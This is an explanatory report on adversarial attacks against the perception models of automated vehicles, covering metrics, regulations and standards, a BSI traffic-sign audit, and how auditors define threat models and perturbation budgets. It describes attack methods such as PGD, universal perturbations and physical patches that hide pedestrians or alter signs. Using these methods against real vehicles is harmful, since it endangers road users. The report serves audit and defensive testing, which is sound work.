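# Adversarial attacks on perception models in autonomous driving and how to choose them for an audit

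## What perception models do and what it means to attack them

A perception model is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns raw sensor data into a description of the road: which objects are there, what each part of the image shows, and how far away things are. Nearly all perception models are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) fitted to labelled examples during training. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the network's input, small or confined to one spot, that makes the output wrong even though a person would still interpret the scene correctly. An auditor runs such attacks within stated limits and measures the resulting failures.

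### One camera frame through the vehicle

A camera behind the windscreen supplies the vehicle with a stream of frames. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded street scenes in 50 cities with a two-megapixel automotive camera at 17 frames a second, which leaves about 60 milliseconds between frames. In the classical design, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, each frame passes through a chain of modules. Perception finds and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates where other road users are and how fast they are moving. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning picks a trajectory for the vehicle, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

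This report covers three perception tasks. Object detection produces a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, including those showing road, sky and other things that can't be counted as separate objects. Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel. Tracking then follows objects across frames. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two European Union bodies, describes trackers that give each object an identifier, keep it consistent from image to image and estimate the object's heading and velocity. Because the planner uses tracks built over many frames, one missed detection does not necessarily affect braking.

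The industry has been moving away from this strict division. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the driverless-taxi company moved from specialised modules (one for pedestrians, one for tracking cars, one for traffic lights) to fewer, larger models. The architecture in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) still has a recognisable perception stage. An encoder fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and outputs objects and semantic labels, a decoder predicts and plans, and a separate layer checks the resulting trajectories. End-to-end research models learn the whole path from sensor to driving action. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some of them skip the intermediate steps altogether, while others still learn detection, segmentation and depth as auxiliary tasks.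 Perception outputs therefore often still exist inside the system, and an auditor with enough access can attack and score them. If a network goes straight from pixels to steering, the auditor can measure only the driving action.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) warn in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that perception outputs feed planning and control with little human oversight, so an error can spread and grow. Additional sensors and trajectory checks like Waymo's are meant to prevent this.

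### Scores for the three tasks

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap. A detection counts as correct when its class is right and its IoU with a real object passes a threshold, often 0.5. If the detector also reports boxes it is less confident in, it finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually makes more false reports (lower precision). Average precision summarizes this trade-off for each class by averaging precision over levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over all classes.

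Definitions of mAP vary, though. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages it over several IoU thresholds as well, whereas older work on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, reports it at 0.5 alone. Including stricter thresholds lowers the average, so two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same thresholds.

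In segmentation the regions are sets of pixels. For each class, Cordts and colleagues count over the whole test set the pixels that a model labels correctly (true positives, TP), those it wrongly assigns to the class (false positives, FP) and those it misses (false negatives, FN):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over the classes, 19 in the Cityscapes benchmark. Because IoU counts pixels, one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh many distant ones. Cityscapes therefore adds a variant that gives small instances more weight. The Cityscapes paper also took the correct labels, shrank them to half resolution, enlarged them again, and scored the result as if a model had produced it. The ordinary IoU hardly changed, while the weighted score clearly fell. An attack that erased only distant pedestrians could likewise leave the ordinary score almost unchanged.

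Depth is harder to estimate. Two cameras side by side can recover distance by geometry, but Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) point out in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* that infinitely many scenes could have produced any single image. A network working from one image therefore has to rely on cues such as perspective lines, object sizes, position in the image and haze. Overall scale is especially uncertain. On indoor scenes, correcting only the average log depth of each prediction cut their network's error (in log units) from 0.28 to 0.22.

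Two error measures recur in depth papers, and *Pyramid Feature Attention Network for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2024) gives both. Write dᵢ for the true distance at pixel i, d̂ᵢ for the predicted one, and N for the number of pixels with a known true distance:

Absolute relative error = (1/N) Σ |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| / dᵢ

Root mean square error (RMSE) = √[ (1/N) Σ (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)² ]

Suppose a car 10 metres ahead fills 1% of the measured pixels, and a model places it at 20 metres while getting every other pixel right. The absolute relative error is 0.01 × (10/10) = 0.01, and the RMSE is √(0.01 × 10²) = 1 metre. Neither number would alarm anyone reading a benchmark table, even though the model has doubled the distance to the car. The scores also exclude errors outside the evaluated area and range. On KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark, the true distances come from a lidar that covers only the lower part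 of the image, and evaluations often restrict the range to 50 or 80 metres, as *Sparse-to-Continuous* (2018) does.

None of these scores measures how well the vehicle drives. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the detection metrics that perception modules optimise may be only weakly related to planning.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. An evasion attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Write x for the image, y for the correct answer, f for the network and δ for the change to the pixel values. The attacker looks for

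max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid image.

The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and "valid" means that every pixel value stays within its range, 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, a detector's training loss typically adds up errors in class, box position and whether the box contains an object. An attacker can target any one of these errors.

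The attacker cannot try every δ, so they use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel value, six million for a two-megapixel colour image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for the weights during training, also computes this one, in one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a small δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(f(x), y) + δ · ∇ₓL. A small step along the gradient therefore raises the loss, and millions of tiny pixel changes that each raise it can add up to a large effect. The approximation fails for larger δ, so most gradient attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

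The norm ‖δ‖ₚ defines what "small" means. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L0 is the number of values that change. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale. If every value in the two-megapixel image moves that far, the L2 length (with pixels scaled to 0–1) is about 77, but in a 224 × 224 picture it is about 12. L2 budgets are therefore comparable across resolutions only after the tester divides each by the square root of the number of values in the image. A printed patch is closest to an L0 attack, since it changes few pixels but may change each one completely.

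An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the answer in advance, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign, and lowers the loss on that answer instead of raising the loss on the correct one.

So far, δ has been specific to one image. An attacker can't know a moving vehicle's next frame in advance, but can use a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on most images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes early universal perturbations by Metzen and colleagues that could remove pedestrians from a segmentation model's output for road scenes. These perturbations also had a high probability of working on images outside the set used to compute them.

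Computing ∇ₓL requires white-box access, in which the tester knows the model's architecture and weights. With black-box access, the tester can at most submit inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes gray-box cases in its taxonomy of attacks, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies them as a test against the worst-case adversary. A tester without gradients can either compute δ on another model and try it on the target, which is a transfer attack, or improve δ step by step using the target's own outputs, which is a query attack.

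### From image classifiers to detectors

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. NIST traces them to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to construct them by gradient optimisation. One of those groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. They reversed the fixed-budget problem by looking for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, and tuned the weight until the label flipped.

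For AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two levels out of 255. The network labelled every altered picture shown as an ostrich. Some examples also fooled other networks, though the proportion varied a lot. Examples computed on a small digit-reading network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units in 6.6% of cases. Theorists are still studying why such examples exist, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from essentially the same definition.

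A classifier makes one decision per image, while a detector or a segmentation network makes thousands. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats each of those decisions as a separate target, which means every pixel in segmentation and every candidate box in detection. For each target, the algorithm picks a wrong class and subtracts its score from the correct class's score. It then follows the gradient that reduces the sum of these differences over all targets. The sum excludes targets that the network already misclassifies, and the algorithm runs for at most 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection. Detection was harder to attack because the altered image can cause the network to propose new candidate boxes that the attack never covered. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked a much denser set of about 3,000 candidates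 per image instead of 300.

With full access to the models, the attacks lowered the mIoU of one segmentation network from 65.49 to 4.09 and the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 69.14 to 5.92. Without that access, perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with another backbone (the network's feature-extracting part) lowered the same detector's mAP only to 66.01. These experiments used mid-2010s models and everyday photographs, although two other groups attacked segmentation on Cityscapes street scenes at about the same time. Newer 3D detectors, both lidar-based and camera-based, have also been attacked successfully, as Gupta and Passerone (2026) show in their survey in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*.

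### Poisoning, model extraction and bad weather

Evasion attacks target a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before deployment, so the fault is already present when the vehicle goes into use. In model extraction, an attacker with query access works out the model's architecture or weights. This breaches confidentiality without changing the vehicle's predictions, but it may give the attacker a copy good enough for white-box attacks. Gupta and Passerone count eight ways to attack a vehicle's vision system, and an evasion test covers only one of them.

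Rain, glare and dirt also make models fail. Dede and colleagues note that sign recognition suffers under direct sunlight, in heavy precipitation and when obstacles or stickers cover part of the sign. Adversarial perturbations differ because they are chosen by following the model's gradient, which makes them far more damaging than random changes of the same size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with changes of standard deviation 0.063. Random noise of standard deviation 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable for people, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. Xie and colleagues lowered a segmentation network's score from 65.49 to 4.09 with their perturbations. When they shuffled the rows and columns of those perturbations and applied them at the same strength, the network scored 65.47.

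A model that withstands noise may therefore still fail under an attack a fraction of the size. A test with small perturbations also cannot replace a weather test, since heavy rain changes an image far more than any usual ε allows. Weather tests need separate data, which Cityscapes cannot supply because Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow.

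## What regulations and standards require of an adversarial test

As of December 2026, the rules for road vehicles require manufacturers to assess risks and to test, but none of the texts discussed below prescribes an attack, a perturbation budget and a pass mark for a perception model, so the auditor has to derive them. A German project has published a procedure for doing this and tried it on a traffic sign classifier.

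### Cybersecurity: UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs official permission, called type approval, before it can sell a new model. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approval in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which is in force. The manufacturer must run a certified cyber security management system, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type, and perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The approval authority then tests a sample of those measures, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on risks rated as high.

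The regulation specifies no test method for perception models and no error rate. Its annex of threats deals mostly with intrusion, such as compromised servers, spoofed radio messages, tampered updates, malware and weak encryption, and does not mention adversarial examples by name. However, the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" beyond the annex, so if the vehicle acts on the signs it reads, an auditor has a good case for including a doctored sign. A manufacturer might object that the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that paint on a stop sign is not such a threat, but the same definition covers the vehicle's functions as well as its parts. If the manufacturer rates the risk as high, the sampling rule directs the authority's own tests towards it.

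Approval authorities can also set thresholds. They must use a common database to share the methods and minimum performance levels they have adopted, so an auditor should ask the responsible authority whether it has set any. The manufacturer must document its tests and their outcomes, and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the engineering standard that manufacturers commonly follow to meet these duties. It requires a threat analysis, in which the engineer lists what needs protecting, works out how someone could attack it, rates the harm and feasibility of the attack, and decides what to do about the risk. The analysis can also cover a doctored road sign, since feasibility depends on factors such as expertise and equipment. However, the standard doesn't specify how to handle machine learning. *Towards Audit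 Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, a 2023 conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, counts it and Regulation 155 among the traditional texts without specific guidance for AI.

UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has assigned AI-related cyber risks to its cyber security group, according to UNECE minutes. One amendment under discussion in 2026, the UK's *UN R155* (2026), would instead cover risks that arise when someone hacks the operator of an automated fleet.

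### Safety: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 (2018 edition) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It grades each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, with a total of 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each development and test method.

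A network that misreads a doctored sign has not malfunctioned in this sense, because the hardware and software are running as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, such as a camera function that fails in low sun. Weather tests therefore fall under this standard, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, so deliberate attacks are left to ISO/SAE 21434. Neither safety standard specifies an adversarial test or a minimum robust accuracy.

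Certificates under these standards also cover less than their names might suggest. Audi (2025) reports that an external technical service confirmed the company's compliance with ISO 26262. The service confirmed the development process but did not measure how a particular network behaves under attack.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects these standards to AI. Alagarswamy and colleagues, who wrote when it was still a draft, say it defines risk factors for the behaviour of AI in vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, then collect evidence and argue that the component meets them. An adversarial test can supply some of that evidence, but the developer has to choose the attack and the pass mark based on the requirements it derived.

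### General guidance: ISO/IEC 24029 and the NIST taxonomy

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers measuring the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1 (2021) surveys the available methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods for proving that no input change within a stated range can alter the output in a stated way. Such a proof can cover adversarial perturbations, whereas an attack that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Neither part specifies how wide a carmaker should make the range or how many failures are acceptable.

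NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes attacks more precisely than these other documents do, but it is voluntary guidance and sets no pass marks. It classifies attacks by the stage of machine learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a test with doctored signs, an auditor would record the stage as deployment, the goal as an integrity violation (the system keeps running but gives wrong outputs), the capability as control over inputs but not over training data or weights, and the knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. Two laboratories that record these details can tell whether they tested against the same kind of attacker.

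### The EU AI Act and how far it reaches cars

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Its list of threats includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it terms adversarial examples or model evasion. It specifies no test method or numerical requirement.

The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts products covered by certain existing laws, including the EU's vehicle type-approval regulations, from most of its provisions. Instead, the Act amends those laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. The Commission's existing rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) cites, date from 2022,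 before the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected requirements tailored to the automotive sector to follow later. An auditor can use Article 15 to describe the threat, but can't fail a car's perception model for breaching it directly.

The Act's explicit duty of "adversarial testing" applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it does not cover a traffic sign classifier. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) turns the duty into a criterion for transport that requires documented, standardised test protocols, but the paper is mainly about language models.

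### The new UN rules on automated driving

UNECE's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The same technical requirements come in two legal forms. AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company, explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that countries can write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law, while under UN Regulation 185 participating countries recognise one another's type approvals.

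These rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver within its operational design domain. To demonstrate this, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) requires a safety management system, a combination of virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment. But this benchmark applies to the driving, and neither UNECE's summary nor AUTOCRYPT's account mentions adversarial inputs or a limit on perception errors. For cybersecurity, AUTOCRYPT refers to the principles of Regulation 155. Still, if a sticker that would fool no competent driver makes the vehicle run a stop sign, that would be hard to reconcile with the safety case.

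More detailed technical rules for AI may not follow. UNECE (2024) recommended that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment. A later presentation in the UN discussions, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes an "AI Management System" that would regulate AI through company processes instead of technical requirements. That approach would not change who chooses the attacks and limits.

### AIMobilityAuditPrep: 50 requirements and a procedure

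Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has worked on this problem for several years. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) used traffic sign recognition to work out how to test a network against both natural disturbances and attacks. BSI then funded AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, because standards, methods and requirements for the risks specific to AI in cars were still missing (BSI, *AIMobilityAuditPrep*, 2022).

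The project team extracted what was relevant to AI from existing safety and security standards and added requirements of its own. The resulting 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole mobility system and others only to the AI subsystem. The team left out fairness and privacy.

Following ISO 26262, Alagarswamy and colleagues marked each requirement at each ASIL as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o). An auditor is meant to determine the ASIL of a function and read off the requirements that apply. The three requirements that their paper presents don't illustrate this selection, because all three are highly recommended at every level from A to D.

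For each selected requirement, the auditor then takes three steps:

1. Choose the parameters for the use case, with domain experts if necessary, and justify them.
2. Describe the audit procedure. A metric-based requirement calls for a technical test, an evidence-based one for a review of documents, code or data.
3. Assess the results and give a verdict of pass or fail.

The first step matters most. Requirement 7, for example, reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." A model can't pass or fail this requirement until someone has chosen a performance measure, a worst case and a limit.

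To try the procedure, the team compared ten driving functions by safety relevance, complexity, ease of attack, resources needed and how well the results would carry over to other functions. They shortlisted lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant, then picked the sign assistant because it was the simplest, although it was the least relevant to safety. Readers can therefore learn more from the example about the procedure than about the functions that most need an audit.

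### The traffic sign classifier under audit

A sign assistant shows the driver which signs currently apply. Typically, a detector finds the signs in the camera image and a classifier then identifies each one from the cropped picture. Alagarswamy and colleagues tested only a classifier, a ResNet-18 (a widely used 18-layer image network) that they trained on a public dataset with 43 classes of German signs. They did not add altered images, such as artificially rainy ones, to the training data. They assumed that the sign assistant might count as ASIL A if a vehicle also used its output to regulate speed.

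| Requirement | Test | Condition for a pass | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain, 2,580 images | Accuracy above 90% | About 79% | Fail |
| 7: worst-case error | PGD attack, budget 0.3 | Accuracy above 90% | About 21% | Fail |
| 30: independent datasets | Review of documentation, code and data | Training, test and evaluation data independent | Three disjoint datasets | Pass |
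| 33: explained decisions | Heat maps for 60 images per class | Decision depends on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Centre of the image matters most | Pass |

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change within the budget. The paper justifies the 90% limit on the grounds that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistance system would still be reliable enough at that accuracy. It presents both the limit and the choice of rain as examples, and calls for a rationale from domain experts in any real audit.

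The 11-point shortfall in the rain test is too large to be sampling error. With 2,580 images, the margin of error around 79% is about 1.6 percentage points. The cause of the shortfall is less clear, because the paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. An image-processing library also generated the rain, and its drops may not resemble real ones. The paper calls for experts to check this.

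A more basic problem with the PGD result is that the paper gives neither the norm nor the pixel scale for its budget of 0.3. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the norm is L∞, every pixel value may move by about 76 of 255 grey levels, which is plainly visible and nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. If 0.3 is instead an L2 length on the same scale, and the pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, the root-mean-square change is 0.3/√3072, or about 1.4 grey levels, which is too small to notice. The two readings differ by a factor of 55. The 21% accuracy left after the attack is also a reason for caution, because an undefended network would normally get almost nothing right under a well-run PGD attack of 76 levels per value. Either the real budget was smaller or the attack was weaker than it could have been.

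Even a weak attack can justify a fail. PGD found wrong answers for roughly four images in five, and a better attack with the same budget could only have found more. Someone could still dispute whether the budget was reasonable. A pass would need much more support. If the classifier had scored 95% under attack, the auditor would first have had to rule out that the attack was too weak.

The verdict also covers less than Requirement 7, which the project assigns to the entire mobility system. The test involved no detector, no sequence of frames and no vehicle. A classifier with 21% accuracy on single attacked pictures might do better or worse in a system that processes many images of the same sign as the vehicle approaches it.

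The two passes are also open to question. Disjoint datasets are not necessarily independent, and according to the paper, pictures from one video of a scene should not be split between sets. Heat maps centred on the image are weak evidence when the detector has already cropped the picture around the sign. The network passed the explanation test but missed the accuracy limit under attack by 69 points, so the heat maps are evidently a poor indicator of robustness.

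### Why physical attacks matter more

Alagarswamy and colleagues remark that PGD is a digital attack, and that physical attacks in the environment pose a larger threat and are more important to test. The main reason is that physical attacks require less access. To change pixels between the camera and the network, an attacker must already have broken into the vehicle's electronics, and someone with that much control may have easier ways to cause harm. A physical attack may need only a printed sticker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes stickers on real signs and posters that cover or imitate whole signs, and singles out attacks that hide a sign from the system. A test of the classifier alone would miss a hiding attack that stops the detector from passing the sign on.

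The digital test is still useful because it is cheap and repeatable and can reveal a weakness before anyone prints anything. But its accuracy figure does not estimate how often a sticker would succeed on the road, and published physical attacks do not establish that rate either. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* starts from the open question of whether any of these attacks work generally against commercial systems.

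### What came after the project

BSI, ZF and TÜV Informationstechnik continued with AIMobilityAudit, which B2B Cyber Security describes as a project to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations by September 2024. In January 2025, BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* to UNECE's working party on automated vehicles. The subject and timing suggest that these guidelines came out of the project. A companion UNECE record calls them a BSI Technical Guideline, which BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* had named as the long-term goal. Judging by their title, the guidelines set out a process for deriving requirements. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy ADVISORI, also says the project produced a process, but adds that significant gaps remain in verifiable requirements.

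BSI has since published a draft of A5, a broader framework for auditing AI. The security company usd's notice *A5* (2026) reports that the draft came out in July 2026 and was open for comments until the end of August. The framework applies to AI systems in general, so a carmaker's auditor would still have to supply the driving-specific attacks and limits.

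## Defining the attacker and the size of the attack

A threat analysis produces hazards, such as "the vehicle hits a pedestrian because perception missed them". To test for a hazard, the auditor has to turn it into a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues note that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, a bag over the camera defeats every detector, so it would refute any robustness claim that doesn't limit what the attacker can do.

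### What the attacker wants

The auditor works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to an error in the model's output. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, separates attacks that endanger people from those that make the vehicle break traffic rules or leave it stuck on the road. Each of these outcomes can result from several different model errors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on detectors by the error they cause. The table below follows that list and adds distance errors, which matter for depth estimation.

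| Aim | Change in the output | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | A real object disappears | The vehicle doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Invent an object | The model reports something that isn't there | The vehicle brakes hard or won't move on |
| Mislabel an object | The object gets the wrong class | The vehicle treats a stop sign as a speed limit |
| Displace an object | The box or region moves | A car in the next lane seems to be in the vehicle's own |
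| Distort distance | The object is right but its depth is wrong | Braking starts too late |
| Slow the computation | Outputs arrive late | The vehicle reacts to a scene that has already changed |

Attacks that slow the computation are rare. One example that Winter and colleagues describe, PhantomSponges, makes a detector output so many false objects that removing duplicate boxes takes longer.

Some attacks make the output as wrong as possible without aiming for a particular kind of error. If such an attack halves a detector's mAP, the auditor still doesn't know whether pedestrians vanished or extra boxes appeared. Testing each aim separately is better. *LipSSD* (2026) does this for a hardened detector, using different attacks to invent, hide and mislabel objects, and others that target the class or the box position.

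### What the attacker knows, reaches and may change

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the system works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The weights of a model installed in thousands of cars meet neither condition well, because replacing them means retraining the model and updating every car, and model extraction may yield a usable copy. White-box access is therefore a sensible default for the main test. Black-box tests then show how much harder the attack becomes without the weights. White-box attacks are also more common in research, making up 66.7% of the attacks surveyed by Shen and colleagues, compared with 9.3% for black-box attacks.

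An attacker can reach the model through the scene, the sensor or the vehicle's software. In the same survey, 63.0% of attacks changed the scene, 27.8% interfered with a sensor and 11.1% needed access to the software or its development (some attacks combined these routes). Sensor attacks include sticking a transparent film with coloured spots onto the lens and shining a laser into the camera.

Dede and colleagues compare two of these routes. An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it and can be restored within hours once someone notices. A remote break-in through the head unit (the dashboard computer) is harder to detect and could affect a whole fleet. In their break-in scenario, however, the attacker alters the description of the surroundings that the perception system outputs, so an attack on camera pixels would test the wrong interface.

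The auditor also has to decide how freely the attacker can change the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe five levels of freedom:

- changes that nobody can notice
- changes of any size that preserve the content
- any input that looks ordinary
- any input that carries a required content
- any input at all

A sticker on a stop sign usually belongs to the second level, which allows visible changes as long as the sign remains readable. Gilmer and colleagues also ask who chooses the starting point. Benchmark images are selected at random, but an attacker at a pedestrian crossing can wait for dusk. The test images should therefore include dusk if the operational design domain does.

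### Narrowing one hazard: the missed pedestrian

Suppose the auditor starts with the hazard that the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian at a crossing. The attacker's aim is then to hide an object, which rules out attacks that invent objects. The auditor also has to decide whether mislabelling counts, since the vehicle may still brake for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist but may not brake for one labelled as a plastic bag. The equivalent attack on a segmentation model relabels the pedestrian's pixels as road, and on a depth model it makes the pedestrian appear further away.

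If the attacker can change only the scene, the auditor can drop perturbations of the whole image and consider only patterns, objects and light. The choice then depends on whether the pedestrian cooperates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests patches on seven detectors and shows examples in which the boxes around people wearing them disappear. An attacker who wants to injure a stranger can't choose the stranger's clothes and would need something beside the victim, such as the patches in Winter and colleagues' survey that do not overlap the object they affect. The vehicle's sensors narrow the choice further. If the vehicle also has an infrared camera, the pattern may have to fool both cameras, as a patch described by Gupta and Passerone does.

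After making these choices, the auditor can write a testable requirement: "A printed pattern of at most A3 size on a pedestrian's chest, designed with full knowledge of the detector, shall not make the detector lose that pedestrian in more than 5% of the frames in which it finds them without the pattern, at 10 to 40 metres, in daylight and at dusk." The 5% is only an example, and the auditor must justify the limit used in the actual audit.

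*AdvMTO* (2026) digitally inserts a traffic cone into recorded street scenes, 6.5 metres ahead and at one of three sideways positions. The attack succeeds if the detector's highest confidence for a cone within 1 metre of the true position falls below 0.3. The test used only the 181 of 450 placements in which all three detectors recognised the unaltered cone. This screening isolates the effect of the attack, but it also removes the 60% of placements in which at least one detector missed the cone without any attack. An audit report should give both the number of placements that qualified and the total.

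### Stating a pixel budget

An auditor who reports an attack size such as ε = 8 also has to state the norm, the pixel scale, the resolution and the point in the processing chain at which the attack changes the image, so that another laboratory can repeat the test.

A budget of 8/255 is a change of eight grey levels, or 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many networks also standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.229, a common value for the red channel, the same budget becomes 0.137.

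Research papers give the attack budget ε on a pixel scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) uses ε values from 0.25 to 16 on driving images, which make sense only on the 0-to-255 scale. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) reports that an attack with ε = 0.02 cut a segmentation model's mIoU from 1.00 to 0.48. That ε must be on the 0-to-1 scale, where it equals about five grey levels. An ε of 0.25 would be about 64 grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale but only a quarter of a level on the 0-to-255 scale, a change that disappears when software rounds the pixels to whole numbers.

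Resizing can weaken an attack. Suppose the vehicle halves the width and height of each camera frame by averaging blocks of four pixels. If an attack raises or lowers each pixel by eight levels at random, the typical change after averaging is four levels. An attacker who knows about the resizing can move all four pixels in each block in the same direction and keep the full eight. The auditor should therefore include the resizing step when computing gradients, or apply the attack to the resized image and say so.

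Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can weaken perturbations but is not a complete defence. If the test images come from compressed recordings, the auditor should state whether the attack was added before or after compression, and whether the vehicle compresses its live images. When to add the attack depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who controls the link from the camera needs a perturbation that survives all later processing, while one who controls the memory that feeds the network does not.

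A complete budget might read: "L∞, at most 8 of 255 levels per colour value, applied to the uncompressed 2048 × 1024 camera image before resizing, rounded to whole levels." The auditor should measure the change in the finished images, because the attack software may use ε differently. Winter and colleagues cite one detector attack that changed pixel values by up to 7 when set to ε = 5.

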